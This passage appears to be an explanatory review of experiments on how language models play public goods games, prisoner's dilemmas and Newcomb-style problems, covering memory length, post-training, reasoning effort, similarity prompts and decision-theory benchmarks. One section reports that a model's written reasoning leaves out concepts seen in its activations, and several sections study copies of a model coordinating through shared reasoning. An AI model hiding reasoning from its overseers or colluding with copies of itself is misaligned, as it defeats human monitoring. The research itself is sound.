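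In the three o3-mini rows, the average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, which does not fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. The evidence is thin, since high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the others. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72 per cent of its tokens here but cooperated in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's one-shot trials, so how cooperative a model appears can depend on the game.

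Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models to explain their decisions and had GPT-4o classify the explanations. Agents in increasingly cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than agents in groups that moved towards defection. The defecting agents more often appealed to the Nash equilibrium or the benefit of free-riding. In one reply, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", a goal that again does not appear in the prompt.

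Llama 3.3 70B also mentioned its payoff, but wrote that a full contribution would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". The claim about its own payoff is wrong for a single round. If all seven copies are in one group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Its other reason, that contributing might influence how others reward and punish, is more defensible. Llama also earned more than o1-mini over the whole game, at 46.8 tokens per round compared with 39.8.

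### Whether the gap has closed

Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defects in one-shot games with or without reasoning. So, at least for that model, direct and reasoned answers no longer differ when the prompt asks for maximum points.

The goal in the prompt may explain part of this. GPT-4o contributed in about 20 per cent of its decisions in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, compared with 96 per cent when it answered Li and Shirado's prompt directly. In both games, contributors got back half a point for each point they gave, so they lost the same amount per point. But the goal was not the only difference, because Tewolde and colleagues also asked for probabilities and GPT-4o explained its choices in their game.

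Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, provide a better comparison because they tested seven open-weight models with and without written reasoning and kept the goal the same. They described a repeated game with a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked the models to seek the highest total payoff in the long run. When the models could see no previous rounds, they cooperated in 87 to 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions if they answered directly, and in 3 to 82 per cent if they reasoned in writing first. Every model cooperated less with written reasoning. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, fell from 99.9 to 2.7 per cent.

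A stated goal therefore does not always remove the gap. The gap may have closed in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment because of newer training, a prompt about a single round, or both. Testing one recent model with and without reasoning, and with and without a goal, would help separate these explanations. Without such a test, it is unclear whether new models that answer directly would still cooperate in a one-shot game with no stated goal.

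### Longer histories

*The Memory Curse* mainly studies the effect of how much of the past a model can see. Copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Their prompts included between 0 and 80 previous rounds. The study covered seven models, for a total of 28 combinations of model and game.

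With written reasoning, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or higher. The size of the fall varied. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent in the trust game, while Mistral 7B fell from 37.8 to 34.8. Cooperation was most stable in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated in at least 99.9 per cent of decisions whether they saw one previous round or 80.

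A long history could lower cooperation because the prompt becomes harder to process or because it contains more defections. Liu and colleagues separated these explanations by keeping the trust game history at 80 rounds and replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent of decisions for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 9.5 to 84.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The content of the history therefore matters more than its length. A sensible player should also treat a partner with a long record of cooperation differently from one with a long record of defection, so this result doesn't show that the models were making a mistake.

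The harm comes from how the two copies affect each other. If one defects and the other retaliates, both defections remain in a long history for many rounds and can prompt further retaliation. A two-round history soon drops them. When Liu and colleagues paired a copy of Llama 4 Scout given two rounds of history with one given 80, the first cooperated in 32.3 per cent of decisions and the second in 4.2 per cent.

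Written reasoning usually reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, the published rates show an average fall of about 10 percentage points across all 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation fell in 17 combinations, stayed the same in seven and rose in four. The largest rise was Gemma's in the public goods game, from 0 to 53 per cent. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 85.2 per cent of decisions when it answered directly and 8.0 per cent when it reasoned, but this example comes from a list that gives only the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most.

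The fall in the Qwen example is also less dramatic than it looks, because Liu and colleagues count only the highest price, 5, as cooperation in the traveller's dilemma. With reasoning, Qwen still averaged 3.97 points per round, which is possible only if both copies usually named 4, one step below the highest price and well above the equilibrium price of 2. Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer case of collapse. When it reasoned in the trust game, its cooperation fell from 100 to 6.9 per cent and its average payoff from 10 points to 4.7.

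The same tables show that longer memory lowers cooperation more when models reason in writing. Averaged over the 28 combinations, increasing the number of visible rounds from two to 80 lowers cooperation by about 27 percentage points when models write out their reasoning and about 15 when they answer directly.

### The part played by post-training

Companies build a chatbot in three stages. They train a base model to predict text, train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then reward the answers that people or automated graders prefer. The last two stages are called post-training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, asked which stage makes models sensitive to long histories. They took one model from each stage in seven families, 21 models in all, and had copies of each play 200-round games while seeing either the last two or the last 40 rounds.

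All the models had to write a rationale before choosing, so the differences between training stages cannot come from only some models reasoning in writing. Across six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 11 points after the final stage. Although the average fell slightly in base models, cooperation rose with the longer history in five of the seven. Most of the extra sensitivity to history therefore appears after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards.

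The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only seven families of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the base and fine-tuned stages barely excludes zero, and the interval for the difference between the two later stages includes zero. The training recipes also vary between families.

Post-training lowered cooperation overall as well. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, base models cooperated in about 54 per cent of decisions, compared with 9 to 16 per cent at the two later stages. But choosing at random would produce a similar rate to the base models', and their rate hardly changed when the experimenters changed the benefit of cooperating. In the public goods game, cutting the return on each contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered contributions by about 3 percentage points in base models and 10 at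 both later stages. Base models may therefore cooperate more partly because their choices depend little on the payoffs. The exception was the traveller's dilemma, where post-trained models named higher prices than base models.

Another test in *CoopShift* shows that post-trained models respond to history partly for non-strategic reasons. The experimenters told the models that this was the final round of a public goods game, so keeping the point gave a higher payoff whatever had happened before. Seeing past records still lowered contributions by about 16 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after the final training stage, though the second figure is less certain because the effect varied widely across model families. Even with the records visible, models contributed in more than a third of these final-round decisions, so they did not consistently choose the dominant action.

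One-shot tests can also be a poor guide to repeated play. In the one-shot public goods game, models from the final stage contributed 8.6 percentage points more than fine-tuned models, but they contributed slightly less in repeated play with the longer history.

### Whether the reasoning causes the choice

The experiments that switch reasoning on and off show that asking a model to reason changes what it does, but they don't show that the reasons it writes caused the change. A model might choose an action early and use the rest of the text to justify it.

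Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for the point at which a model's choice becomes fixed. They ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B through 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted 30 rounds against an opponent using one of five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or random choice. The model saw the last ten rounds, and the prompt put the chance of another round at 70 per cent.

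After every sentence of the model's reasoning, the experimenters cut the text off, asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about the next move, and recorded the probability of each answer. The probability of the model's final action typically settled after 98 per cent of the text, whereas it would have settled early if the model had chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. The belief about the opponent settled sooner, after 29 per cent of the text against a constant defector and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat.

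Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. This order is consistent with the belief guiding the action, but a third factor could drive both. In a second test, Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed individual sentences and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. Some removals had large effects, so parts of the text do influence what follows. The test does not directly show how often removing a sentence would reverse the final move, because it measures effects on the wording of later sentences.

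Reasoning improved the model's choices against four of the five opponents and worsened them against tit-for-tat. The model's probability of cooperating with tit-for-tat, which is the best reply, fell from 0.71 before reasoning to 0.35 afterwards. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and a 70 per cent chance of another round, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns 7.3.

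| Opponent | Probability of defecting before reasoning | Probability of defecting after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Chooses at random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Reasoning looks helpful against the first three opponents in the table, where defecting is the best reply, but it also made the model more likely to defect against tit-for-tat. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from a general shift towards defection, which is the best reply to most of the opponents. The model still distinguished between them, defecting less against tit-for-tat than against the others.

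In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about a tit-for-tat opponent, its reasoning had earlier contained the right one. Once both players had defected several times, tit-for-tat looked much like a constant defector. The error is partly unavoidable, because ten rounds of mutual defection fit either strategy. The model's own defections had helped to create this misleading record, much as retaliation does in *The Memory Curse*.

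Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations, using a method that estimates which words the activations make more likely later in the text. In one game against tit-for-tat, words related to exploitation appeared in these estimates about 600 tokens before the model wrote any of them. In 71 per cent of rounds, words about punishment appeared in the estimates but never in the written reasoning. The written reasoning therefore leaves out some of what the model computes. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the move changed, so they did not show that these hidden concepts affect the choice. They also tested only one model of moderate size, and describe its internal representations as guiding the decision without being its only cause.

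### When reasoning supports cooperation

Reasoning does not always push models towards defection. In *The Memory Curse*, the seven reasoning models each cooperated in between 3 and 82 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when they could see no previous rounds, and in at least 99 per cent when they could see one. Players who can see a previous round can reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating can become the better long-term choice. Models that answered directly cooperated at high rates in both conditions. The reasoning models responded more to the change in their situation, though they may have been repeating the cooperation they saw in the record.

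Tewolde and colleagues changed the incentives more directly by letting models sign contracts that move points between players depending on what each one does. In the example matrix, a contract could take 2 points from a player who defects on a cooperator and give them to the cooperator. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. This makes cooperation the dominant action, even though the players still care only about their own points.

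Contracts and mediation were among the most effective ways to bring about cooperation in the experiment. In mediation, players can let a third party act for them according to a published plan. Since the models mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play, selfish reasoning can lead to cooperation when the rules reward it.

Training may also teach models to reason in ways that sustain cooperation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they focused on future rounds and long-term benefits. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, which was not part of the training. They didn't select the examples by the action taken, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking reasoning they collected ended in cooperation,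 so the model could have simply learned to cooperate. Training another copy on cooperative examples that never mention the future would show how much the style of reasoning contributes. Matches against a constant defector would show whether the trained model can still protect itself.

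## When the other player is expected to reason alike

Contracts make models cooperate by changing the payoffs. Several recent models also cooperate under unchanged payoffs if the prompt states that the other player reasons much as they do. Kundu and colleagues found this in six of nine models, all of which defected essentially every time when the prompt did not mention similarity.

The usual argument for defecting compares payoffs within each column of the matrix without accounting for how likely each column is. This doesn't matter when the two players' choices are unrelated. But if their choices tend to match, a player is more likely to meet a cooperator by cooperating than by defecting. If their choices always match, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

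### Two copies of one model

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should take this similarity in reasoning into account. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best expected result, and it holds the other player's choice fixed because neither player can influence the other. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected result given that the player chooses it, so it treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's.

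Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses Newcomb's problem to explain the difference between causal and evidential decision theory. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if a near-perfect predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the money is already in place and box A adds $1,000 either way. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because people who do that almost always find the million.

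Two copies of one model that receive the same prompt are in a similar position, with the other copy in place of the predictor. The causal argument for defecting is that neither copy can affect the other's answer, and defecting earns one point more whatever that answer is. A defender of this argument can admit that two defecting copies earn less than two cooperating ones. On this view, each cooperating copy was lucky to have a cooperative partner, and would have earned 3 instead of 2 by defecting while its partner still cooperated.

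The evidential reply is that the partner would probably not have cooperated in that case. Both copies have the same weights and prompt, so an argument that persuades one will very likely persuade the other. A copy that concludes it should defect has learned that its partner is probably concluding the same, so it can expect 1 point, compared with 2 if it had concluded it should cooperate.

Randomness complicates both arguments. Chatbots usually sample their replies, so two copies with the same probability p of cooperating may still give different answers. In the example matrix, each copy averages 1 + p points, so a higher p is better for both. But once p is fixed, a copy that defects earns one point more than it would have by cooperating. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the model is choosing one answer or the probability that both copies share.

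### The switching point

Exact copies are a special case. Suppose instead that the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. A player who defects then earns P for certain, because the other player defects either way. A player who cooperates earns R with probability b and S the rest of the time. Under evidential reasoning, cooperating is better when

bR + (1 − b)S > P, which means b > (P − S)/(R − S).

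With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is one half. Multiplying every payoff by λ does not change the threshold, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Raising only R from 2 to 2.5 lowers the threshold to 0.4, and raising only P from 1 to 1.5 increases it to 0.75. The temptation T does not appear in the formula, because on this assumption a defector never meets a cooperator.

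If the other player instead chooses the opposite action whenever it doesn't match, a defector sometimes earns T, and the threshold rises to (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), or three quarters in the example matrix. The table gives the expected points under both assumptions.

| Chance of a match (b) | Cooperate | Defect, if the other otherwise defects | Defect, if the other otherwise does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
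| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kundu and colleagues found that most models that did this calculation assumed an unmatched player defects, though a few assumed that player does the opposite of what the model does. In one reply, at a similarity of 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, the figures in the first and last payoff columns. A model that switches at 80 per cent instead of 60 may therefore be doing correct arithmetic on a different reading of the prompt.

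Kundu and colleagues use the same idea to define a new kind of equilibrium, which they call a similarity equilibrium. Both players use the same strategy, and neither expects to gain by switching if the other would make the same switch with probability b. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 both players must choose whatever is best for two players who always act alike. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how models behave and leave open whether an ideally rational player would follow it. A similarity equilibrium does not always exist, and their traveller's dilemma has none when b lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

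### Nine models and a similarity score

In the main experiment, Kundu and colleagues used the example matrix and told models to maximise their own points. They also told each model that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours", and defined this as how alike the two agents are in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem. They told models that each agent was independently maximising its own points and that both could see the score. An earlier draft of the prompt described the model only as X per cent similar to its opponent. They dropped it because some models interpreted the number as a chance that the answers were correlated, while others speculated about shared style or values.

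The scores ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten samples from each model at each score. All the models could reason in writing before they answered.

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
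| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 per cent when the score is 80, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes throughout, with a slow rise |

The six models that went from no cooperation to full cooperation reached it at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. These scores are a little above the threshold of one half, but close to what the two readings in the previous table would produce. Ten samples per score are enough to show such large changes, but not to locate each switch exactly.

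Concern for the other player does not seem to explain the change. Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important at every similarity score, and collective welfare was mostly absent. Superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. This is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for reasoning that players in the same position will reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind.

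GPT-5.4 mini shows how the same premise can lead to defection. At 100 per cent similarity, it compared the two columns, found that defecting was dominant, and then used the similarity to predict that the other player would defect too. Claude Haiku gave almost the same argument at 100 per cent in at least one reply. Its cooperation fell above 80 per cent, possibly because it read 80 per cent as a probability to use in a calculation and 100 per cent as a statement that both players would spot the dominant action.

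A single model can also argue for either action at the same score. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the two actions tie at 50 per cent. It cooperated in one reply and defected in another, because defecting has the better worst case.

### Changing the payoffs, the effort and the wording

If models compare expected points, the score at which they switch should change with the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues tested this on Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma, five of the models. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. They then made cooperation more valuable, first with payoffs of T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and then with T = 11, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. The first change lowers the threshold from one half to one fifth, and the second lowers it to one tenth.

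Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now reached almost full cooperation at similarity scores of 10 to 30 per cent. Claude Haiku also began cooperating at lower scores than before, but it still cooperated less when the score was very high. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated. This is good evidence that the first three models use the payoffs, because a model that had only learned to associate high similarity with cooperation would not be expected to cooperate at 20 per cent.

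Another version gave only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. A ranking is not enough to calculate a threshold, but the pattern was much the same, with lower cooperation rates at the scores where models switch. The pattern held because the models filled in payoffs themselves in their written reasoning, usually 3, 2, 1 and 0, evidently from the textbook matrix.

More reasoning did not simply make Gemini defect more. Kundu and colleagues tested it at four levels of reasoning effort, and at the lowest they asked for a decision with no written reasoning. Cooperation rose with similarity at every level. It rose most gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort, where Gemini defected below 50 per cent similarity and cooperated above it, as the formula recommends.

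Some models behaved differently when the other player was described by how different it was instead of how similar, even though 20 per cent different means the same as 80 per cent similar. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same with either wording. With the second wording, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma cooperated only when the other player was 0 per cent different, and Claude Haiku defected at every score. Gemma's sharp switch in the main experiment was therefore partly due to the word "similar".

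The models had more trouble with the three-player public goods game, in which a contributor loses half a point. Each of the other two players contributes with probability b and adds half a point, for an expected gain of b, so the threshold for contributing is again one half. Gemini contributed at high rates from a similarity score of 60 per cent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 per cent similarity, the chance that both other players contribute is only 25 per cent. That could explain the models' reluctance, but it doesn't justify it if the aim is to maximise expected points, because even one other contributor adds to the score.

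### Scores that carry no information

The evidential argument works only if the score helps predict what the other player will do. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told the same five models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included expert exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test, questions about everyday interests, and two random processes, die rolls and coin tosses.

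The source of the score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement between random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100. Gemini and Claude Haiku still responded to the random scores. This is partly excusable because independent coin tosses agree about half the time, so a very high score over a long series would be unusual and might be a sign of a hidden link between the players. But a link between two series of coin tosses would not show that the players reason alike about a dilemma.

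Gemini can therefore calculate correctly without checking whether the number in the prompt is the right probability to use. A similarity score can have an effect even when its value is missing, since Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

Naming a source also changed Claude Haiku's behaviour. Its cooperation no longer fell at the highest scores and was generally high from 60 per cent upwards. The peak at 80 per cent is therefore specific to Claude Haiku with one particular prompt. Depending on which of the three wordings was used, the model defected at every score, cooperated only in the middle of the range, or cooperated at all high scores.

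Kundu and colleagues then gave models real scores, calculated from how much their answers to some of the benchmarks agreed. The published average payoffs imply that the models cooperated about 73 per cent of the time when the score came from moral dilemmas. The figure was under 2 per cent when the score came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because the models' answers differed so much.

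When the models judged their similarity on the exam themselves, cooperation rose to about 62 per cent. Each model read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers, and rated how similar the other model was to itself. Models tended to find one another's reasoning familiar even when their answers disagreed, so a score based on their own judgement can support cooperation that their actual level of agreement would not.

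### Shared reasoning or shared identity

A prompt that tells a model it is playing a copy of itself implies both that the other player is the same model and that the two will probably make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separates these two factors in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The expectation that both players will choose alike therefore explains cooperation with a copy better than loyalty does.

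The same study found that identical instructions to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions. One possible reason is that "rational" is ambiguous here, since causal and evidential decision theory are both accounts of rational choice but recommend opposite actions.

### Which decision theory models favour

A more direct approach is to ask models about decision theory. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. It is now a benchmark called DTBench, which has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers. Some ask what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, for example. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on these 407. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box or two.

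Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which understood decision theories better tended to prefer the evidential answers. Anthropic reported the same correlation in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote. Anthropic found it again in the later card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where understanding and agreement with evidential answers both rose when its models used more reasoning effort.

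The dataset can't easily distinguish evidential decision theory from functional decision theory, a close rival, because players following either theory take one box and cooperate with an exact copy. Under functional decision theory, a player chooses as if setting the output of its reasoning procedure wherever that procedure runs. The two theories lead to different choices in cases such as a blackmail puzzle in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for $100 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and you will pay, or if there is a scandal that will cost you $150 million and you will refuse. A player following evidential decision theory pays, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. A player following functional decision theory refuses, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal and a player who always refuses receives such letters only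 when there is one.

In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the earlier card, people who had worked on the dataset acknowledged that the two theories give the same answer to almost every question in it. The correlation with capability is therefore consistent with a preference for either theory.

Anthropic looked for evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning and found 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it judged that evidential decision theory gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it judged that the theories disagreed, and it sided with functional decision theory in ten. These counts rely on the model's own view of what each theory recommends, because Anthropic had no expert labels. In the blackmail puzzle, Mythos 5 also recognised the paper that the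 problem came from and recalled the answer defended there, so its choice may have come from memory as much as from conviction.

Functional decision theory explains Opus 4.7's answers less well. Emery Cooper, a co-author of the dataset, examined 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer, leaving out questions that also test other attitudes. In Cooper's view, functional and evidential decision theory give the same answer on 13 of them, so most of the model's departures were from both theories.

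A stated position does not show that a model calculates expected payoffs either. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, reports that all seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. It then asks whether they would change their answer if box B held at most $1,001 instead of $1 million. With that change, the predictor must be right more than 99.95 per cent of the time, rather than 50.05 per cent, for one-boxing to have the higher evidential expected value.

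DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 did much the same calculation as DeepSeek, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. It found that taking one box was worth about $990 and taking both about $1,010, but still took one. There were too few replies to show much about how often each model would switch. Grok's answer does show that a model can stick to taking one box, the evidential theory's most famous conclusion, even when its own calculation favours taking both.

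Training can also change a model's position. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note, describes reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Kimi K2.6. Each payoff was one point lower than in the example matrix. For every prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 replies, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the replies that scored above the group average.

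This method rewards defection even though the players are copies. If eight of the 16 replies cooperate, each cooperating reply averages −0.07 points against the others and each defecting reply averages 1.07, so training strengthens defection. If all 16 had cooperated, each would have earned 1 point, but none would have scored above the average. The scoring holds the other replies fixed, as causal decision theory does.

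In one reply from the start of training, Kimi identified defection as dominant but cooperated, reasoning that its copy would do the same. It also said that many such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation, so it may have been giving the answer it thought was expected. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way.

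The change therefore extended to abstract questions that were not part of the training. But the experimenters chose an artificial setting that would produce the effect easily, and they consider it very unlikely that companies train their models on this exact game. Ordinary training with several agents might have a similar but weaker influence. If so, it has not been strong enough to reverse the trend among Anthropic's released models, in which more capable models give more evidential answers.

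## Repeated games: the temptation, the expected length and the last round

Several models that defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperate when the prompt says that the game has several rounds. They may be playing soundly, since a partner who meets them again can punish a defection, or they may cooperate out of habit whenever a prompt mentions further rounds. To find out which, experimenters vary the game's expected length and how much a defection earns. A player who only wants points should cooperate less when the game is likely to be shorter or defecting earns more. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changes its behavior, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B change theirs unevenly.

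### When cooperation pays

Always defecting is not a dominant strategy in a repeated game, as the ten rounds against tit-for-tat showed. Against grim trigger, the loss from defecting is easy to calculate because one defection ends cooperation for good.

Whether it pays to defect on a grim-trigger player depends on the stopping probability w. A game that ends with probability w after each round lasts 1/w rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns R/w. Defecting from the start earns T once and then P in each later round, and there are (1 − w)/w later rounds on average. Cooperating is at least as good when

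R/w ≥ T + P(1 − w)/w.

Multiplying both sides by w and rearranging gives

1 − w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the continuation probability. On the right, T − R is the defector's immediate gain, and T − P is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in every round the game reaches.

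With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. The table shows the expected points against a grim-trigger player.

| Stopping probability (w) | Expected rounds | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 104 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 1 (one-shot) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible, but Tewolde and colleagues note that it remains an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round, however long the game. A model that defects in a long game may simply expect its partner to do the same. Below the threshold, no strategy can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round, because grim trigger is already the harshest punishment and a player can always secure at least P by defecting.

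### The strategies of five models

Pal and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and labelled cooperation L and defection R. Their basic prompt gives the length of the interaction only as "several rounds", so the model has no continuation probability to compare with one half. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials. As before, the model's own previous move comes first.

| Model | First round | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D | Closest known strategy |
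|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models kept up mutual cooperation. When the other player took advantage of them, four always retaliated, while Llama played a form of tit-for-tat in which it sometimes did not retaliate. The models differed most in what they did after their own defection. GPT-4o and Gemini kept exploiting a partner who had cooperated, while Claude and Llama returned to cooperation.

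Forgiver, the strategy that matches Claude's answers, defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player did not, so its punishment lasts one round. A constant defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on against it, which averages 3, the same as a cooperator earns. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes defecting better. Pal and colleagues tested each strategy against a million random memory-one opponents and counted those that earned more against it than a copy of itself would. For Forgiver, the share was about 2 per cent at w = 0.01, 22 per cent at 0.1, 50 per cent at 0.2 and 100 per cent at 0.5.

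The study calls a strategy a "partner" if it always cooperates with a copy of itself and no opponent can beat it in this way. In an endless game, all five models' strategies qualify. With 100 expected rounds, only GPT-4o's and Llama's do. By this measure, the two models without extended reasoning did better than GPT-5, which ran at high reasoning effort.

Claude's strategy nevertheless won 12 of 15 round-robin tournaments among the five models' strategies. It probably did well because the other strategies nearly always kept up mutual cooperation, so it rarely met an opponent that exploited its short punishments. Some margins were tiny. In the tournament based on the table above, GPT-5 beat Claude by 0.0001 points.

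These strategies also depend on how much history the prompt contains. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude made amends less readily. It cooperated in all 50 trials when told only that it had exploited its partner in the previous round, but defected in all 50 when also told that both players had cooperated in the round before that. GPT-5 used the extra round more sensibly. It never cooperated when its partner had defected after mutual cooperation, but it cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when the partner's defection followed its own, as if it accepted the retaliation. Llama became so much more forgiving overall that its strategy was no longer an equilibrium.

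### Changing the expected length

Pal and colleagues then added a sentence giving the probability that the interaction ends after each round, which they set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The expected length therefore ranged from 100 rounds to two. A probability of 0.5 is exactly at the threshold for sustaining cooperation, so cooperation can be sustained at all four settings. A model that still cooperates at 0.5 isn't necessarily wrong if it punishes defection hard enough.

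Gemini and GPT-5 both moved in the expected direction. Gemini opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials at w = 0.01. At w = 0.5 it did so in 10 trials according to the published table of counts and 23 according to the table of strategy estimates, a large fall in either case. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation but cooperated less often after it had defected. Its cooperation fell from 43 trials to 9 after exploiting its partner, and from 50 to 32 after mutual defection.

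Claude gave the same answers at every stopping probability. Llama was almost as consistent, but it played grim trigger, which is an equilibrium across the whole range. GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear pattern.

Adding the sentence about the game ending changed Llama's play the most. Without it, Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 trials after exploiting its partner and in 28 after mutual defection. With it, both figures fell to zero at w = 0.01, even though the expected length was still 100 rounds. GPT-4o, by contrast, sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, which it never did without the sentence. Both models evidently reacted more to the mention of an ending than to its probability.

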